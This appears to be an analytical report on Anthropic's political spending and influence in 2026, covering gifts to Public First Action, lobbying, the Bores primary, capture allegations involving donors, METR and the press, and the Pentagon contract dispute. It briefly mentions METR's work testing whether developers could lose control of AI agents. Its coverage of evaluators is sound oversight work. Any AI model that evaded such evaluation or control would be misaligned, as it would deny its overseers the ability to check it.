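Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million in February 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections, as Transformer later reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Most reporters had taken the gift for election money, including Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Federal law forbids government contractors to make political contributions, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift was legal. The restriction may therefore reflect legal caution more than self-restraint. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed the group could spend Anthropic's money on campaigns.

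When Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift in July, it wrote that neither gift could be used to "influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026).

The restriction matters less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, an advertisement can praise a politician without asking for votes. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. Second, spending more on education raises the amount a nonprofit may spend on elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep politics below half its budget.

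The other donors are mostly unknown. The Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three quarters of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Public First Action also supplied 94% of the money raised by Defending Our Values, according to filings in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). It is doubtful that Anthropic supplied most of the network's money, although Citation Needed's *Public First* (2026) says it did. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had by then given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

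### Do safety-focused labs spend more?

The table below compares the companies with the two networks. The first-quarter lobbying figures come from Tech Oversight (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), with Google's usual level taken from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The totals for the Leading the Future network come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* (2026). A dash in a company's row means that the two networks' filings list no gift of $1 million or more from that company.

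| | Lobbying, Jan–Mar 2026 | Lobbying, Jul–Sep 2026 | Money for political groups | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.1 million | $40 million to Public First Action | The company |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | — | — |
| Google | $4.1 million | Usually over $3 million | — | — |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million | $65 million to its own committees, $25 million of it later refunded | The company |
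| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $2.2 million | — | — |
| Leading the Future network | Not applicable | Not applicable | $80.8 million raised, $37.3 million spent on candidates | $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife |
| Public First's super PACs | Not applicable | Not applicable | $26.4 million spent on candidates | Mostly Public First Action, whose donors are largely secret |

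Anthropic lobbies more than OpenAI. It spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But in the third quarter it spent only about a third as much as Meta. Issue One (2026), which campaigns for limits on money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent in the second quarter, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

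Meta also made the gifts most similar to Anthropic's. It gave $65 million to committees that work on state elections because it fears a patchwork of state AI laws and because money has more effect there, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The largest committee reported to the tax authorities and another to California, according to Freeman's *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (2026), so a search of FEC records could easily miss the money. Over the summer the committees returned $25 million to Meta, which would describe this only as part of "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The remaining $40 million equals Anthropic's total, but Meta's committees could back candidates.

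Anthropic falls well behind if personal political spending by the people who run the labs is also counted. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put more than $445 million into the election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a total of $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

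Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent money on the midterms, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Public First, which supports regulation, says it spent more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Less than half of Public First's figure appears in FEC records as spending for or against candidates, so outsiders mostly have to take its word for the rest.

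### The Bores primary

In June 2026 Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. He is the only candidate Leading the Future has spent money to oppose. The plan resembled one that Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, used in 2024, when it spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and so warned other politicians not to cross the industry. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the main outside spending, to which the later filings add a little:

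- For Bores: $15 million from the Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from a group that the crypto executive Chris Larsen funded, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, a group with money from AI workers.
- Against Bores, or for his main opponent, Micah Lasher: $8.2 million from Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

The filings also link some of this money to people at Anthropic. Between 8 and 11 June, four of its employees gave the Public First super PAC a total of $2.15 million. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) reports that the super PAC sent $2 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June, eleven days before the vote. An Anthropic researcher also gave DREAM NYC $790,000.

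Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. The AI groups backing Bores had outspent Leading the Future by about two and a half to one, but the outside money was much more evenly split once Bloomberg's is included. Lasher also had other advantages, such as the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the ads. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the election. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous, his supporters' money may have moved the odds, or he may have been a good candidate. Lasher's victory was also not very convenient for Leading the Future. He supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the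 race that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

The victory had other drawbacks. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman called off a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the vote.

### The general election

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's in November. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 won. But Leading the Future had spent money on many safe seats, whose occupants would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was.

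When Leading the Future did take risks, it often lost. Its biggest general election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The network spent $5.2 million on Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans it supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

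Public First could count among its successes the House victories of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a sweeping AI law in Colorado. It was less successful with Republicans. In one Florida district it spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primary. The country swung to the Democrats that day, so results like these are a poor measure of either network's power.

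### The $200 million claim

Some conservatives argue that Anthropic is effectively a branch of the Democratic Party. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* counted more than $174 million in donations from the company's chief executive, board members and investors. A later version of the claim is that Anthropic's circle gave over $200 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

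Employees gave only about $1 million of that, or 0.5%. Most of the rest came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who sits on Anthropic's board. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. Hastings gave more than $20 million, all before he joined the board in May 2025. The Washington Examiner also mentions $5.6 million that Sam Bankman-Fried, another early investor, gave to support Joe Biden in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded.

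The $40 million is clearly Anthropic's, because it came from the company's own funds. Amodei's personal gifts are harder to classify, since he runs the company and its policies affect his fortune. The case for attributing an investor's gifts to Anthropic is much weaker, because the company couldn't direct them and the investor, Moskovitz, was a major Democratic donor before it existed. If his gifts count as Anthropic's, then the $116 million that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave this cycle, mainly to Republicans, should also count as OpenAI's and xAI's, because their firm has invested in both.

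Anthropic's people do lean towards the Democrats, as the claim says. Amodei gave more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees before the 2024 election. Filings compiled in Transformer's *Anthropic* show that employees gave $5.29 million to AI-related political causes in the 2026 cycle. About $780,000 of that went directly to candidates' campaigns, all of them Democratic. But the largest share, $3.15 million, went to Public First, whose network backs both parties. Anthropic's official PAC, funded by voluntary employee donations of up to $5,000 a year each, also gives to both.

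### What political money buys

Researchers have found that campaign money usually wins fewer votes than donors might hope. Rich donors tend to back candidates who would do well anyway, which makes the effect of money hard to isolate. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by studying races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000, or roughly $250,000 in today's money, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

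The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that mail, calls, visits and advertising had no effect on average on how people voted in general elections, though few of the experiments tested television. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. This supports Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries, and makes the Bores race a fairer test of its spending than the Graham race.

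Donations also seem to have little direct effect on how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, contributions had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest.

Money may do more to get donors a hearing. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had an activist group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Everyone who would attend had donated to campaigns, but the group revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often. A company with a draft bill to hand out would certainly want such a meeting, even though it doesn't secure a vote.

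Lobbying can be a good investment even when it rarely works. The economist Karam Kang studied energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly. The average return was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. If an AI law would cost Anthropic $1 billion, a year of lobbying at its current rate of about $8 million would pay for itself by cutting the law's chance of passing by 0.8 percentage points. Any lab therefore has good reason to lobby, whatever its aims.

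It is also easier to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wants no law has to persuade far fewer people. CoinGape's *Coinbase Cuts Q3 Lobbying After CLARITY Act Senate Defeat, Here’s All* (2026) reported that the crypto industry's main bill failed with 49 votes in September 2026 despite years of heavy spending, although regulators then began writing some of the rules the industry wanted. Public First's donors need Congress to act, while Leading the Future's donors could get much of what they want from a deadlocked Congress, except for a federal law overriding the states.

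The choice of recipients reveals more about the donors' aims than the totals do. People at Anthropic gave money to help elect legislators who had written laws binding companies like their own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want no regulation. The company itself could still publicly fund those legislators' allies while privately asking for weaker clauses, as critics of its October draft suspect.

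A donor controls politicians only if they cannot defy it, and several have already defied their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. A network that Anthropic helps to fund gave Bores $15 million of support. Four months later he publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, though he had already lost his race by then.

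## People: hiring, grants, evaluators and the press

Some of Anthropic's early investors also fund people who warn about AI, test it, report on it or advise governments about it. Critics think this gives the company power that campaign and lobbying records don't show.

The Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) set out the fullest version of this accusation on X on 14 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off" and called for a congressional investigation. His account starts with Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, who put his Anthropic shares into a charitable foundation. When the shares rise, the foundation can give more to groups that warn of catastrophe and to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei wants working inside the labs. Bass argues that public fear then creates demand for regulation, METR helps to supply it,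 and Anthropic gains. In his account, nobody has to give orders, because everyone in the chain does better when Anthropic does. The post had drawn nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, without checking whether it was true.

### What control would require

Other critics add government fellows and former officials to the chain. At each link, control requires more than a payment or a friendship:

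| Link | What critics allege | What would make it control |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups | They choose grants to help Anthropic, or at its request |
| Advocacy groups | The groups campaign for rules Anthropic wants | They drop positions that would hurt Anthropic in order to keep their grants |
| Evaluators | METR owes its funding to Anthropic's success | METR softens or withholds findings that would damage Anthropic |
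| Officials | Fellows and former colleagues write the rules | They put Anthropic's wishes ahead of their duty to the government |
| Journalists | Grants pay for frightening coverage | Donors pick stories or stop them |

The innocent explanation is that some rich people were afraid of AI, so they invested in the lab they considered most careful and also paid for research and campaigning. That would produce nearly all the same ties. To show control, a critic needs a case that this explanation doesn't account for, such as a group that withdrew a criticism of Anthropic after hearing from a donor.

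The full chain is also less likely than any single link. If each of the five links independently had a 50% chance of being real, the chance that all five were real would be about 3%. But one real link could do harm by itself. An evaluator that went easy on Anthropic would be a serious problem even if every journalist and official were honest.

### Moskovitz and Tallinn

The first link is partly real, since two of Anthropic's early backers are also major donors to AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, as Wilcox reports. Moskovitz took part in the round but did not lead it, contrary to Erickson's Townhall column. Tallinn finances grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

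Forbes estimated that the Anthropic stake Moskovitz and Tuna had donated was worth $500 million, and later that it was no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Bass claims the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. This is hard to check because the foundation's latest tax filing, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, groups its investments in private companies together and doesn't name Anthropic.

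Moskovitz answered that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him "no personal benefit". That addresses the suggestion that he funds warnings about AI to make himself richer, but not Bass's main point, because groups that hope for grants would still have reason to want the shares to rise. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. But its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025.

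The Bull Moose Project describes the whole network as a $43 billion machine, but by its own count the donors have spent only $5.9 billion and promised the other $37.8 billion. The total also doesn't show who directs the money.

### Is METR independent?

METR tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran the team and made it a separate organisation in 2023. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026).

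David Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He is right that they are intertwined. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, reports in *INVESTIGATION* that Christiano once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who used to work at Coefficient Giving.

METR's funding also has some connection with Anthropic's investors, though not quite the one Bass describes. METR names many of its donors, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them, but the list ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's 2021 round; individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has also invested in Anthropic; and grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and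 Flourishing Fund. Other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, have no obvious stake in the company. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, so it probably doesn't depend on any single small donor, but the public list doesn't give amounts.

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said that METR was open to gifts from lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It also competes with the labs for staff, so an evaluator who upsets a lab may be upsetting a future employer. If METR can't remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the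 assessment concerned.

Reliance on the labs for access may be a bigger weakness for METR than money. METR uses large amounts of free computing from the labs, in the form of tokens, the units by which companies meter use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in a lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but it is doubtful that it meets the operational part, because it could hardly do its present work if the labs cut off its access.

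The terms of METR's work inside Anthropic make it harder for the company to suppress a bad finding. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and METR can publish without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how it builds its models. But Anthropic chose the evaluator, and the announcement doesn't oblige it to continue the arrangement.

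Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a commercial partnership to sell Claude to businesses, so it looks less independent than METR by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose co-founder signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Choosing Hugging Face would suggest that Anthropic doesn't want only friendly inspectors.

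Protos calls METR's reviews of Anthropic "curiously positive", but a positive review may be correct. A better test would compare METR's findings on Anthropic's models with other evaluators' findings on the same models, or with how METR treats labs that its donors don't own. Working with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, METR investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and published a 91-page report in August. The report shows that METR can embarrass a lab that gives it access, but it would be stronger evidence if the lab had been Anthropic. Sacks has shown that METR has conflicts of interest, but nobody has yet shown that they changed any of its findings.

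### Fellows and former officials

Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda. Outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, and members can ignore the fellows' advice, but an office with few technical staff may rely heavily on the one person who understands the subject.

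Two months later Politico reported on the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND researchers had helped prepare President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. Trustees had no financial stake in the company, and Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Still, his two roles tied Anthropic more closely to the people drafting rules for it than the fellowships did.

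The complaint continued after Biden left office. In Fox News' 2025 article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his AI fears in government and at its contractors. In a 2017 speech, Matheny had urged effective altruists to take government jobs, saying that even fairly junior ones could carry "incredible influence". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk.) RAND replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views in policy and simply encourages talented young people to enter public service.

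The speech is good evidence of a plan to gain influence, but Matheny gave it four years before Anthropic existed. The results also didn't last, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His administration has since fought Anthropic in court. A network that controlled the government through its staff would probably have prevented at least one of these actions.

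Companies also hire people who have left government. Wilcox names two former Biden officials at Anthropic:

- Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at the National Security Council.
- Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models. Wilcox places her in the company's policy operation, but she joined to lead its work with nonprofits and other public-interest users.

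Anthropic has recruited Republicans too. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, sits on its board, and its national security advisers have included Patrick Shanahan, Trump's former acting defence secretary. OpenAI also hires from both parties. It appointed Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency under Trump and Biden, to its board and employed a former aide to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham as a lobbyist. Investors have moved the other way, into the White House. Sacks came from his own venture capital firm, and Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders finance Leading the Future.

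Former officials know whom to call in government, and an official who hopes for a job at a company might treat it gently. Calling this state capture would require evidence that a lab offered someone a job in return for a decision. The accusers haven't produced such evidence against Anthropic or its rivals.

### Tarbell and the press

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters, places fellows in newsrooms and gives grants for coverage of AI. Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund it. Wilcox says its institutional grants range from $50,000 to $500,000 or more and mentions fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Bass says Tarbell has published "AI Doom articles" in The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times and TIME.

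That wording understates the independence of the newsrooms that host fellows, whose editors can reject or rewrite a story. Funding can still shape coverage without anyone interfering in a particular article, because it pays for more reporters on one subject than a newspaper would otherwise employ. Readers might therefore see more stories about AI risk than editors would have commissioned without it, even if every story is accurate.

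Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the news site that has compiled many of the campaign filings on AI money. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says the site takes no payment from companies for coverage and currently carries no advertising. Reporters with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, may not cover that company directly. These rules do less to prevent an editor from quietly avoiding a subject that might annoy a donor.

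Transformer's reporting is some evidence that it isn't protecting Anthropic, because it pursued two stories that a publication with that purpose would have had good reason to avoid. Its questions led Anthropic to disclose the limits on the company's first gift to Public First Action, and it traced employees' money to the groups supporting Alex Bores.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's post soon had more than 100 million views, and 27 members of Congress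 shared it.

Coxon spent about four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make the labs cut corners.

Other researchers had given similar warnings but attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026) discussed why two days later in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Critics thought the attention had been organised, and they had some good evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. According to The Stanford Review, three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo,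 a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Wilcox adds that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day.

Coxon also had older ties to the movement. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. The next year Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, and Goertzel concedes that public records no longer seem to show who received what. Goertzel, an AI researcher, concludes that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he trained any large models, but thinks his fears are sincere.

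Somebody clearly planned the publicity, because a newspaper can't publish an interview about a resignation before the news is public unless the person has spoken to the paper in advance. Such planning is fairly normal for people who accuse a powerful employer. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021, gave documents to The Wall Street Journal and had professional help with the press before she revealed her name on television.

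The Stanford Review infers a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for a government slowdown, running from the Hugging Face attack in July to Amodei's essay on 12 September. Erickson suggests in a column that the effort served regulatory capture. But most of the documented helpers oppose Anthropic on important questions. Calvin went on to lead the criticism of its draft bill, and DEY has worked with people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the race altogether. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a departing employee's accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives was unlikely to help the sale. The scare may have prepared the public for Amodei's proposal four days later, but it would have had the same effect if the campaigners had acted without Anthropic.

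Erickson's column cites the researcher Parker Thayer, who sampled 3,500 accounts that had reposted Coxon and found that 76% were foreign. This statistic is weaker than it sounds because most X users live outside the United States, so a popular post would probably draw mostly foreign accounts anyway.

No one has proved that Anthropic or its investors knew of the resignation campaign beforehand, let alone paid for it or directed it. An email about the campaign between the company and the organisers, sent before it began, would prove that the company knew.

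### The White House memo

Later that month a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Scoop* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

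The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the network and calls their ties to it, including Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot". It also lists causes likely to offend conservatives, such as veganism, without tying them directly to Dario Amodei.

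Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Even people within the movement found this evasive. A post on its own forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, contrasted those remarks with Karnofsky's job at the company and Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

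The memo is therefore right that the ties are close and that Anthropic plays them down, but this doesn't show that the movement takes instructions from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial reprinted from The Economist, argues that effective altruists helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control AI, and that to a degree they now do. It adds that they probably sped up AI by creating more competing labs, which a well-run conspiracy to slow AI down would not have done.

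### The groups that turned on Anthropic

Unlike the innocent explanation, Bass's theory predicts that if money tied to Anthropic controlled the AI safety groups, they would frighten the public about AI in general while protecting Anthropic. In November several of them did the opposite. The Dossier noted that the MisAnthropic Statement carried the names of Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the leaders of the campaign group ControlAI.

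These groups are close to the centre of the supposed network. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has been a major donor to MIRI. CAIS received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Their leaders attacked the company the day before its shares began trading, when it could most damage the donors' investment. This is hard to reconcile with central control. The Dossier, which is hostile to both sides, treats them as two factions, one loyal to Anthropic and one that wants to shut the race down.

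Hendrycks, however, claims that others stayed silent because they feared losing funding. If he is right, the signatures show only that some groups could sign without that fear. The Future of Life Institute could, since in 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. A small group that depends on yearly grants from Moskovitz's foundation would be taking a much bigger risk, and its staff might keep quiet even if nobody had threatened them.

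The claim is difficult to test because frightened people rarely say so in public, and silence has other explanations. Some people at these groups admire Anthropic or hope to work there, and others may have disliked the statement's vague wording or the accelerationists who signed it. Hendrycks organised the statement, which gives him a motive to think that more people agree with it than signed it. Grant records from the next year or two could help test his claim. It would look much stronger if donors with Anthropic shares cut off groups that signed while renewing grants to similar groups that didn't.

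His worry may also become more justified. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and if much of that goes to AI safety, a growing part of the field will depend on money from the company it is supposed to criticise. The founders could reduce the problem by giving through funds that they don't control and that sell the shares quickly, so that grantees' budgets no longer depend on Anthropic's share price.

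## Contract terms: the Pentagon dispute and other clashes with Washington

In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Dario Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". Nobody else has made the accusation so literally. The two men were negotiating a contract at the time. Anthropic soon took the dispute to two federal courts, so many of the men's emails and Michael's later declarations are now public.

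### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won places in the same programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

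Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

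In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

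Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could eventually remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency can lawfully buy many kinds of commercial data about people, and it could use a model to combine them into a profile of almost anyone. This objection is more political, because Amodei was saying that the law permits too much, and it gives the strongest support to the charge that he was putting his own judgment above that of elected officials.

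### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses and made two threats.

One threat was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. The other was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Both threats make sense as ways to pressure a supplier, but as Lin pointed out, the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

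Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

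A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised the ban on commercial activity.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Anthropic received notices under two laws. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C.

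### Michael's account of the contract

Michael explained the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. Pentagon regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one himself, while still negotiating with the company he was assessing.

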